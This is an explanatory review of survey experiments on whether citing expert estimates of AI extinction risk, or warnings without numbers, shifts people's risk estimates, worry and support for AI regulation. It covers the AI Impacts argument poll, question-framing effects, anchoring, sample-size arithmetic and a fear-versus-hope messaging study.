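# Does citing expert estimates of AI extinction risk change public and elite opinion? The experimental evidence

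## What are extinction estimates, and how is their effect on opinion tested?

An extinction estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. People who work on AI often call it "p(doom)". Researchers give such estimates in surveys and public statements, and advocates quote them to win support for regulation. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a survey of researchers and the personal estimates of two prominent figures to argue for halting the race to build AI that surpasses humans.

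Advocates who quote a number this way assume that people who hear it will see the risk as larger and then want governments to act. Social scientists can test that assumption even if the estimates are inaccurate. They can test it on the general public and on elites, meaning people with unusual expertise or power over policy, such as researchers, forecasters, officials and legislators.

### Where the estimates come from

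The most quoted figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of the extinction question, researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that the middle 90% of those answers ran from 0% to 70%.

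Campaigners can therefore accurately quote several different figures from a single survey, including "5%" and "about one in six". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a second version of the question, which covered only the next 100 years. In their summary, Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

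Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean alarmist. One concern is that alarmed researchers were more likely to reply, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods addresses fairly well. About 15% of some 20,000 invited researchers took part, the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This doesn't establish whether AI researchers can forecast extinction at all, and AI Impacts itself treats the figures as rough guesses.

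The 5% median is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not released the results when it published the FAQ, and in November 2026 Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed mid-2024 answers from 4,260 researchers. They deliberately did not ask for probabilities, which they think mask the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported the newest survey of AI researchers in November. More than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this policy preference can't be converted into an extinction estimate.

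Individuals' figures are harder to compare, because each speaker picks the event, the deadline and the conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has given a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, 2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that the chance was above 10% within one decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, September 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates of about 50% with no stated deadline from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10–25%, but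 for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which humanity might survive. Named estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

Two people who give the same probability for the same event may mean different things by it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, divides an expert's belief into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety would state a probability of 25%. So would an expert who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and ignorant about the rest, because this expert's evidence splits in the same one-to-three ratio. A listener who hears "25%" cannot tell the two apart. Shendruk (2026) calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting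 the extinction math*.

People may interpret the same extinction estimate differently, which matters for persuasion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside an AI company can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People elsewhere may hear it the way they would hear a 10% chance that their plane will crash.

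### Three kinds of message

A numeric-estimate message quotes a probability from an expert or from a survey of experts. Hubinger's post is one example, and another would be "Half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more."

A qualitative extinction warning raises the same prospect without giving a probability. The best-known example is a sentence published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a more recent example, a statement by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that there is "meaningful risk" of an irreversible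 loss of control.

A concrete-harm message describes a present or near-term harm, such as job losses, damage to children, bias or misinformation. It could cite one of Shendruk's examples, in which scammers used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

Comparing people who receive a message with an expert's numeric estimate to people who receive no message cannot show that the number itself changed opinion, because the message also contains the idea of extinction and the authority of an expert. To isolate the number's effect, researchers need two messages that are identical except that only one includes a probability.

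### Five things a message might change

Researchers can measure at least five outcomes that commentators often treat as the single event of "changing minds." Each outcome depends on things that a message may not change.

| Outcome | A typical measure | What else shapes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own probability | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction?" | Trust in the expert, prior views of what AI can do |
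| Worry | "How worried are you about AI?" | How vivid and how near the harm feels |
| Policy support | Agreement with a particular rule | Trust in government, party loyalty, expected costs |
| Salience | Where AI ranks among the country's most important problems | How bad the other problems are |
| Action | Signing a petition, contacting a legislator, changing a vote | Time, effort, and whether the act seems likely to help |

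When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). This does not contradict the 5% median from the earlier survey, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

What people believe about AI and what they do can differ just as widely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Salience is how an issue ranks against others, so worry about AI can rise while AI still ranks below the cost of living. Forecasters who made predictions for 2025 were about right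 on AI's benchmark scores but overestimated its salience to the public, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Effects also tend to shrink from one outcome to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message raises people's own estimates of extinction risk by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). Suppose also that each full standard deviation of extra perceived risk adds 0.3 standard deviations of support for regulation. If the message works only through perceived risk, it will raise support by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. Multiplying effects this way explains why a message can noticeably change people's estimates but barely change their support for regulation. Support can also rise without a change in perceived risk, for example if a warning from respected scientists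 makes regulation seem more reasonable.

### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns respondents to groups that see different messages and then answer the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party, prior opinion and traits the researchers didn't measure. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference.

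One group normally serves as a control and reads either nothing or a neutral text. If it reads nothing, any difference between the groups could come from the warning itself or just from the minute the other group spent thinking about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, addressed this by randomly assigning 111 AI experts to one of four readings. Three were arguments about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth, the baseline, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

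Careful researchers also preregister their studies, which means they publish their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before they collect data. This stops them from presenting a chance result as the one they set out to test. A study with three messages and five outcomes, for example, involves fifteen comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 54% chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

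Even with random assignment, respondents can change their answers without being persuaded. In a demand effect, they change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants to hear. This is easy to guess when they have just read that experts fear extinction and are then asked about extinction. If the message contains a number, anchoring can also make respondents look persuaded, because the number they give is pulled toward the one they just saw. Researchers can reduce both problems by disguising the study's purpose, asking again days later, or measuring something that takes more commitment than stating an opinion.

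A ceiling effect limits measurable change when nearly everyone already agrees. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about extinction risk. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so agreement could rise by at most seven points. It rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly had more room to rise and went from 73% to 85%, which is a good reason to let respondents choose between degrees of agreement instead of only yes or no.

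That Harvard study was a before-and-after study with no control group. Its 89 matched participants, who had chosen to attend, answered the same questions before and after a 13-minute talk and a longer discussion. Their average estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have pushed answers upward, and without a control group they cannot measure how much of the rise it explains. In before-and-after studies that last weeks rather than an evening, news events could also explain a change.

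CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped. An ordinary poll like this one measures current opinion, but it cannot show which message, if any, led people to that view.

Campaigns often rely on message tests, which compare how several messages perform with an audience. Some are survey experiments. Others are preference tests, which only ask people which message they find most compelling, sometimes through repeated best-and-worst choices (maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff). Respondents are then judging how persuasive a message is, and they may pick one that wouldn't change their own views because they already agree with it.

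### How many people a test needs

Small effects need large samples. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, n is about 1,570 per group. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, 0.1 standard deviations is five percentage points, which would be a respectable result for one short message.

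By the same formula, a study with 45 people per group can detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is 30 percentage points on that yes-or-no question. Few paragraphs of text change people's answers that much. If the true effect were 0.1 standard deviations, a study of this size would detect it only about 8% of the time, and a result would have to reach roughly 0.4 to be significant. A significant result from such a study may therefore be four times the true effect. Field's 111 experts come to about 28 per reading, enough to detect differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more in their final answers.

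A randomised experiment can detect smaller effects if it asks people the same question before and after the message, rather than only after. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, researchers need about half as many people to detect an effect of the same size. However, repeating the question may make it easier for participants to guess the study's purpose.

Comparing two messages with each other requires the most respondents. If a message with a numeric estimate raised support by 0.15 standard deviations and a qualitative extinction warning raised it by 0.10, a study would need about 6,280 people per group to tell them apart reliably. A smaller study that finds "no difference" between the two may have had too few respondents to detect one.

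## Does quoting an expert's number raise people's own estimate of the risk?

Only one study comes close to answering this question, a small online poll that AI Impacts ran in 2024. A message saying that experts put the risk at about 5% did less to raise people's estimates than any of the ten other messages, including one about music. The poll is too small to show that quoting experts backfires, but it plausibly could, because more than half of the respondents had already put the risk above 5%.

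### The AI Impacts poll

Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, and published the results on 4 September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Respondents first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

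Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The argument from expert opinion is that the people best placed to judge the risk include AI researchers and forecasting experts, and that the median members of these groups often give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction or similar disempowerment. The eleventh was a sham argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, though Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity.

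In the main round, 65% of respondents gave the same probability both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points when the sham argument is excluded.

The three arguments that raised estimates the most were that AI could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, that people given far more power might use it in ways others would find catastrophic, and that events could move too fast for humans to steer them. Arguments about AI systems as rivals to humanity came next. The music argument came third from last, and the argument from expert opinion came last. Commenters on the post took this to mean that the expert argument had lowered readers' estimates, rather than just raising them less than the other arguments did.

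Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and warn that they did no careful analysis or error checking. With 500 people spread over eleven arguments, only about 45 read each one. The ratings are also hard to interpret, which is a reason to be wary of preference tests. The music argument ranked third for how compelling people found it, perhaps because some found it convincing as a claim about music. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to 0%.

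### Why quoting 5% might lower people's estimates

Before they read anything, respondents gave a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%. One commenter on the post suggested that people who read the expert argument then shifted toward the experts' lower number. This would be a case of anchoring, and simple arithmetic shows what it would do. Suppose that people move some fraction *w* of the way from their own first estimate to the number they have just read:

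new estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × quoted number

*w* can't be determined from the poll, so this example assumes it is one quarter. Someone who initially estimates the risk at 11% and then reads "5%" would lower their estimate to 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 5, or 9.5%. Someone who starts at 1% and reads the same message would raise theirs to 2%. The table applies the same rule to other expert estimates.

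| Number quoted | Person who starts at 1% | Person who starts at 11% | Group with a mean of 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 9.5% | 19.25% |
| 10% | 3.25% | 10.75% | 20.5% |
| 20% | 5.75% | 13.25% | 23% |
| 50% | 13.25% | 20.75% | 30.5% |

If a message quotes 20%, more than half of the group raise their estimates, but the group's mean falls by a point because the people who started at 60% or 80% move down by more than the others move up. Under this rule, the mean rises only if the quoted number is above 24%. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment and disagree about whether the message worked because one reported the median and the other the mean.

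The arithmetic also suggests that the poll's result may not apply to the numbers people hear now. Axios described the odds that reached the public in September 2026 as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" would barely change the estimate of a person who started at 11%, while a figure of 50% would raise the estimates of most people in the poll. However, people may not move the same fraction of the way toward every number they read, and many would probably give less weight to one that struck them as absurd.

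It is not certain which number the respondents saw. The wiki list of 15 August 2024 and the commenter's account of the poll both give "5%". Two days earlier, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gave the same argument with "0.4% to 5%". Both versions are below the respondents' median, so either would lower most people's estimates, and the range would probably lower them further.

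Anchoring, in the strict sense, pulls people's estimates toward a number even when that number carries no information. But a person who had guessed 24% and learns that experts say 5% has received relevant evidence and could sensibly lower their guess. The formula is the same in both cases, so the poll can't show which one happened. The difference matters to a campaigner because people who sensibly lowered their estimate may also see less need for regulation, while people whose answers were only anchored may feel as they did before.

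The commenter who proposed the anchoring explanation also doubted that people's first answers reflected their beliefs, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. If people overstate their estimates at first, seeing an expert's number could lower the estimate they give without changing what they believe.

### Could it be noise, or distrust of experts?

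Noise could explain the whole result. If all eleven texts had the same effect, the expert argument would have a one-in-eleven chance of coming last. Even the overall rise in the main round is weak evidence that arguments raise people's estimates. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time.

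The evidence for any single argument is much weaker. If 35% of an argument's 45 readers changed their answer, the same share as in the whole poll, that would be about 16 people. At least 13 of them would have to move in the same direction for the result to be statistically significant on a standard test.

Distrust of experts is a second possibility. AI Impacts' list includes the objection that most of these expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none has shown it can forecast speculative events more than five years ahead. Some people who follow the subject closely hold this view. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader was surprised that expert opinion had come out as the least compelling argument there too. Another replied that AI experts had a terrible record, and that their predicted dates for advanced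 AI shifted by 20 years when the question changed slightly.

Distrust of the experts alone could explain why people's estimates didn't rise better than it could explain why they fell. Someone who thinks the experts are guessing has no reason to move toward 5%, or to change their answer at all. If estimates fell, the appeal to authority may have irritated people, or they may have concluded that the case for concern must be weak if this was the best argument for it.

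If anchoring caused the result, replacing "5%" with "50%" should raise most people's estimates, whereas if distrust caused it, the higher number should not raise them and might lower them.

The existing data allow a partial check. Grace and Young published the individual answers, so anyone can see whether people who started below 5% raised their estimates after reading the expert argument and people who started above 5% lowered theirs. Some of that pattern would appear anyway, because people who happen to give an unusually high or low answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time. The pattern would therefore have to be clearly stronger among people who read the expert argument than among those who read about music, and with about 45 people in each group, only a very strong one would show up.

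Another possible explanation is that the expert argument doesn't describe how AI would cause a catastrophe. The most successful arguments all describe a process readers can picture. But the "black boxes" argument does too (developers build powerful systems they don't understand, and these cause harm), and it was among the least successful.

### The form of the question changes the answer

Respondents in the AI Impacts poll gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used the buttons gave substantially lower first answers. Young suggests that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place from memory.

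The buttons are also too coarse to detect a modest effect. The person in the example above who falls from 11% to 9.5% would press the 5–25% button both times, and so would someone who rises to 13.25%. So it is odd that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box. Many of the changes may have had little to do with the arguments.

Counterarguments seem to have made a larger difference than any of this. In the first round, Grace and Young listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. When they removed the objections in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall. The rounds used different samples at different times, so this isn't a randomised comparison, but it suggests that quoting an extinction estimate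 may not raise concern in a public debate, where a sceptic is usually there to reply. A commenter on the post proposed following each objection with a rebuttal to see whether the effect cancels out.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has found a far larger effect from how the question is asked. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the work in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people eight or ten examples of events with their true probabilities, many of them very small, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause,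 it fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that people answered in percentages in the first survey and as a "1-in-X" chance in the second, which also showed them examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Either change could have lowered the answers. A follow-up suggests that the examples lowered at least some of them. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose whichever probability was now the lowest. Karger isn't sure whether these people are very bad at judging small probabilities or were just trying to say that the risk is tiny.

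The lightning example contains no information about AI, so its effect on people's answers looks like anchoring in the strict sense rather than a reasonable response to evidence. This makes it more plausible that quoting a 5% estimate could lower people's answers as well.

These results also make it harder to say what a person's "own estimate" is. Someone who answers 2% on one form and one in 30 million on another probably had no definite number in mind before being asked. Karger recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a podcast host she was an optimist about AI and extinction. When the host asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%, apparently meaning that the risk was low.

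Whether an expert's number should raise or lower people's estimates can depend on how the question is asked. In earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the median American estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common single answer was about 1%. An expert's 5% is reassuring compared with that median or AI Impacts' 11%, but alarming compared with FRI's 2%. A person who started at 2% and moved a quarter of the way to 5% would end at 2.75%. AI Impacts' question was broader, since it included disempowerment and set no deadline, but Rethink Priorities and FRI both asked about extinction from AI by 2100 and still got medians of about 15% and 2%. To predict whether a number will raise concern, a campaigner would need to know the audience's initial estimate, and these polls found estimates both above and below 5%.

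It is unclear whether experts' own estimates depend this much on the form of the question. In 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet repeated the exercise with experts or with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025, someone who co-wrote the institute's report on its expert panel said in a reply to *A major flaw* that the panel now includes tests of question framing, with results to follow. The same person distinguished the effect of wording from the more basic difficulty of measuring very small probabilities. If experts are as sensitive to framing as the public, the numbers that advocates quote also depend heavily on how the question was asked.

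For less extreme events, experts can give higher estimates than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026 about a "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35%. A person who started at 35% and moved a quarter of the way toward the experts would rise to about 42%. Nobody has tested the effect of quoting the 62% figure, but it avoids the main problem with quoting 5% for extinction, which is that the audience may already be more worried than the experts.

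### Numbers compared with words

Research on other risks offers some guidance on what happens when a communicator replaces a word with a number or changes a number's format.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews evidence that people generally see a risk as smaller when it appears as a percentage than when it appears as a frequency, so "a 5% chance" tends to sound less serious than "1 in 20". People also find a frequency more alarming when its first number is larger, so "5 in every 100" tends to sound worse than the equivalent "1 in 20". By this evidence, advocates who quote "5%" are using the mildest-sounding of the three. The review suggests giving the same risk in more than one format to reduce these distortions.

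This need not contradict FRI's result, in which people gave lower probabilities when they answered in the form "1 in X", because reading a risk is a different task from producing one. People who read "1 in 20" can picture one death among twenty people, but when they have to fill in X themselves, they can write a million as easily as a hundred.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how people in 24 countries understood the UN climate panel's probability terms, such as "very unlikely". People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated the likelihood of events that the panel considered improbable. Adding the numerical range beside the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

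If extinction warnings work in a similar way, a person who hears that there is a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI may imagine a probability well above 5%. An advocate who then gave the number would make the message clearer and less frightening. This is an analogy from climate science, and nobody seems to have tested it with AI.

There is a good case for using numbers when the aim is accuracy. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, justifies asking experts for numerical probabilities by citing a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting. The experiment suggested that such numbers carry useful information that verbal judgements don't. That evidence is about how well forecasters express what they know, so it can't show whether listeners will find them persuasive.

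Jeffrey Heninger's 2024 summary of research on communicating uncertainty, written for AI Impacts, concluded that it is fine to express uncertainty numerically, although communicators sometimes worry that admitting how uncertain a number is will make the public stop trusting it. He also concluded that this makes people less confident in the number, as it should. That loss of confidence could be large for an extinction estimate, because the uncertainty is enormous.

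### Why climate consensus messages are a poor guide

The best-studied way of using expert opinion to persuade the public is to tell people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden and colleagues theorize that people underestimate how much scientists agree, and that correcting them makes them more convinced and more worried themselves, which leads them to support more action.

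Telling people that scientists agree changes their perception of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*. A single consensus message raised people's perception of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but their own belief in the science by only 0.12. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested a climate consensus message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. It reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and raised belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10. Its effect on worry was about 0.05 and might have been zero, and it did not directly increase support for public action.

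If messages about AI experts shift people's own beliefs by 0.12 standard deviations, small polls will miss the effect. To detect it reliably, a study needs about 1,090 people in each group, 24 times as many as read each argument in the AI Impacts poll.

A more basic problem with applying the climate research to extinction estimates is that the two figures measure different things. The "97%" is the share of scientists who accept a particular statement, so a high figure means that they agree, whereas the "5%" is the median of widely differing answers. Named estimates of extinction risk run from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group gave 25% and a "sceptical" group gave 0.1%. An advocate can quote the median accurately, but a listener who takes it as the experts' shared conclusion is mistaken, and an opponent can accurately reply that many experts put the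 risk near zero.

Climate messages change perceptions because people's guesses are too low. In the AI Impacts poll, however, most people's own estimates were already above the experts' median, so a message that corrected those estimates would lower them.

An advocate could build a real consensus message about AI by finding a statement that nearly all researchers accept. The statement would have to be much weaker than a probability of extinction, perhaps that the risk is not zero or that it deserves serious research, and it would not include the number.

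### Reporting uncertainty without a single probability

In a brief published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in May 2026, Lohn proposed a way to report what experts think without reducing it to one figure. The brief is about informing policymakers, and Lohn did not test the method on an audience. The method is still relevant to persuasion because it would give advocates and their opponents different numbers to quote.

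Suppose you have seen three of a die's six sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- The *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because you have evidence for a star on only one side.
- The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because you can rule it out on only two sides.
- A reasonable *probability* is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

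The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, both numbers would equal the probability.

Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI and extinction comes more from ignorance than from randomness, so a single probability leaves out most of what a policymaker needs to know. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how certain they are that the event will happen and how certain they are that it won't. The first answer is the Belief, and 100% minus the second is the Plausibility.

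These questions would distinguish between Lohn's two experts who both say "25%". Belief and Plausibility are both 25% for the expert who claims to know everything relevant, but they are 0.1% and 99.7% for the one who knows almost nothing.

This would help a careful reader, but others could quote only the number that suits them. A campaigner could accurately quote the ignorant expert's 99.7%, and a company that opposed regulation could just as accurately quote the same expert's 0.1%. Lohn expects that high ignorance could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". If anchoring is as strong as the lightning example suggests, people's reactions could depend mainly on which number they saw.

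Combining several experts' estimates can also produce very different results. Lohn gives an example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If neither has any evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, combined Belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". People have also had less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability.

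### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the effects of randomly assigning people to a numeric estimate, a qualitative extinction warning or a message about concrete harms. No one seems to have run the simpler experiment either, which would compare two warnings that are identical except that one includes a probability.

The AI Impacts poll can't replace either experiment. Only one of its ten real arguments, the expert argument, contained a probability. It ranked last, but the number may not be why, since that argument, unlike the others, also relied on authority and didn't explain how a catastrophe would happen. None of the arguments was about a concrete, near-term harm. The poll also measured only people's probability estimates, so it can't show whether a reader whose estimate fell from 11% to 9.5% became less worried or less willing to support regulation.

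## Do extinction warnings without numbers raise concern and support for regulation?

Extinction warnings without numbers do raise concern and support for regulation, at least for a few minutes. Americans who had just read an article about catastrophic risks from AI rated those risks higher than Americans who hadn't, and they were more willing to support regulation. The effect on support was probably small, and researchers measured it in the same sitting, so it may not have lasted.

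### Fear, hope or both

The most direct test is a survey experiment on 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger wrote three articles, all explaining that AI seems to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Roniger randomly assigned participants to read one of the articles or to a control group that read none.

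| Outcome | What Roniger asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | How high the existential and large-scale risks are, from 1 to 7, and how likely each is within 5 and 10 years | Fear raised perceived existential risk most, then the mixed article, then hope |
| Regulation | Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | All three articles raised support; hope had the highest average |
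| Pause | Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Fear raised support most |
| Engagement | Intention to read or talk about the risks in the next six months | Fear and hope both raised it slightly |

The fear article changed ratings most visibly at the ends of the scale. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk 7 ("extremely high"), compared with 2% of the control group. That is about 27 people compared with 6 if the four groups were equal in size. The share who rated the risk 1 ("extremely low") was a third of the control group's.

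The three articles did not differ significantly from one another in their effect on support for regulation, so the hopeful article's lead could be due to chance. Groups of 300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so Roniger could also have missed a real difference between hope and fear. It is safer to conclude that a campaigner who wants a new agency loses little by describing solutions, while one who wants a pause may do better to emphasize the danger.

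Roniger wrote only one article per emotion, so something other than emotion could explain why one article did better than another. A commenter on the published summary pointed this out, and Roniger agreed. Roniger also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which means some of the significant results may be false positives. Because the control group read nothing, the warnings may not account for all of the difference between it and the other groups.

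### Does it matter whether people think regulation would work?

Roniger also asked participants which emotions they had felt, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought AI regulation would be. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, as did people who expected it to work. Readers of the hope article were more likely to expect regulation to work, and they rated their article as more credible than readers of the fear article rated theirs. Roniger suggested that these two advantages explain why the hope article did so well at building support for regulation despite frightening people less.

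This fits the extended parallel process model, a theory of fear appeals that Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to the model, frightened people act on a threat if they believe something effective can be done. Otherwise they try to get rid of the fear, for instance by denying the threat. In an article on climate communication, SGR (2022), a British organisation of scientists, similarly concluded that fear appeals work best when they combine a threat with a sense of control.

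*Hope in the Depths of Despair* describes an experiment in which people read about genital warts and then about the vaccine that prevents them. Believing that the vaccine worked raised hope more among people who saw the threat as greater, and more hopeful people were more likely to intend to protect themselves. This may not apply to AI regulation, because people can't set up a federal AI agency themselves the way they can choose to get a vaccine.

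The evidence for Roniger's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the experiment's main results, because Roniger did not randomly assign people to believe that regulation would work. People who believed this may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their support for regulation.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of the public trusts the government and half doesn't. Among those who trust it, 80% think AI regulation would work and 80% support it. Among those who don't, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that, within each half, people who think regulation would work are no more likely to support it than people who don't. In the public as a whole, 67% of those who think regulation would work support it, compared with 50% of everyone else. Despite this gap of 17 percentage points, a campaign that convinced everyone that regulation works would not increase support.

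Trust in government is a plausible hidden cause, although the evidence conflicts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to favour slowing or banning advanced AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulating AI among 14,239 people surveyed in seven countries. An analyst can adjust for trust if the survey measured it, but not for unmeasured traits. People might also decide to support regulation first and then report that it would work.

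A better test would compare two articles that describe the danger in the same way, with only one adding evidence that regulation would work. Roniger's mixed article comes fairly close, because it described both the danger and efforts to reduce it. It did not raise support for regulation significantly more than the fear article did, which is a reason to doubt that adding a remedy to a warning makes a large difference.

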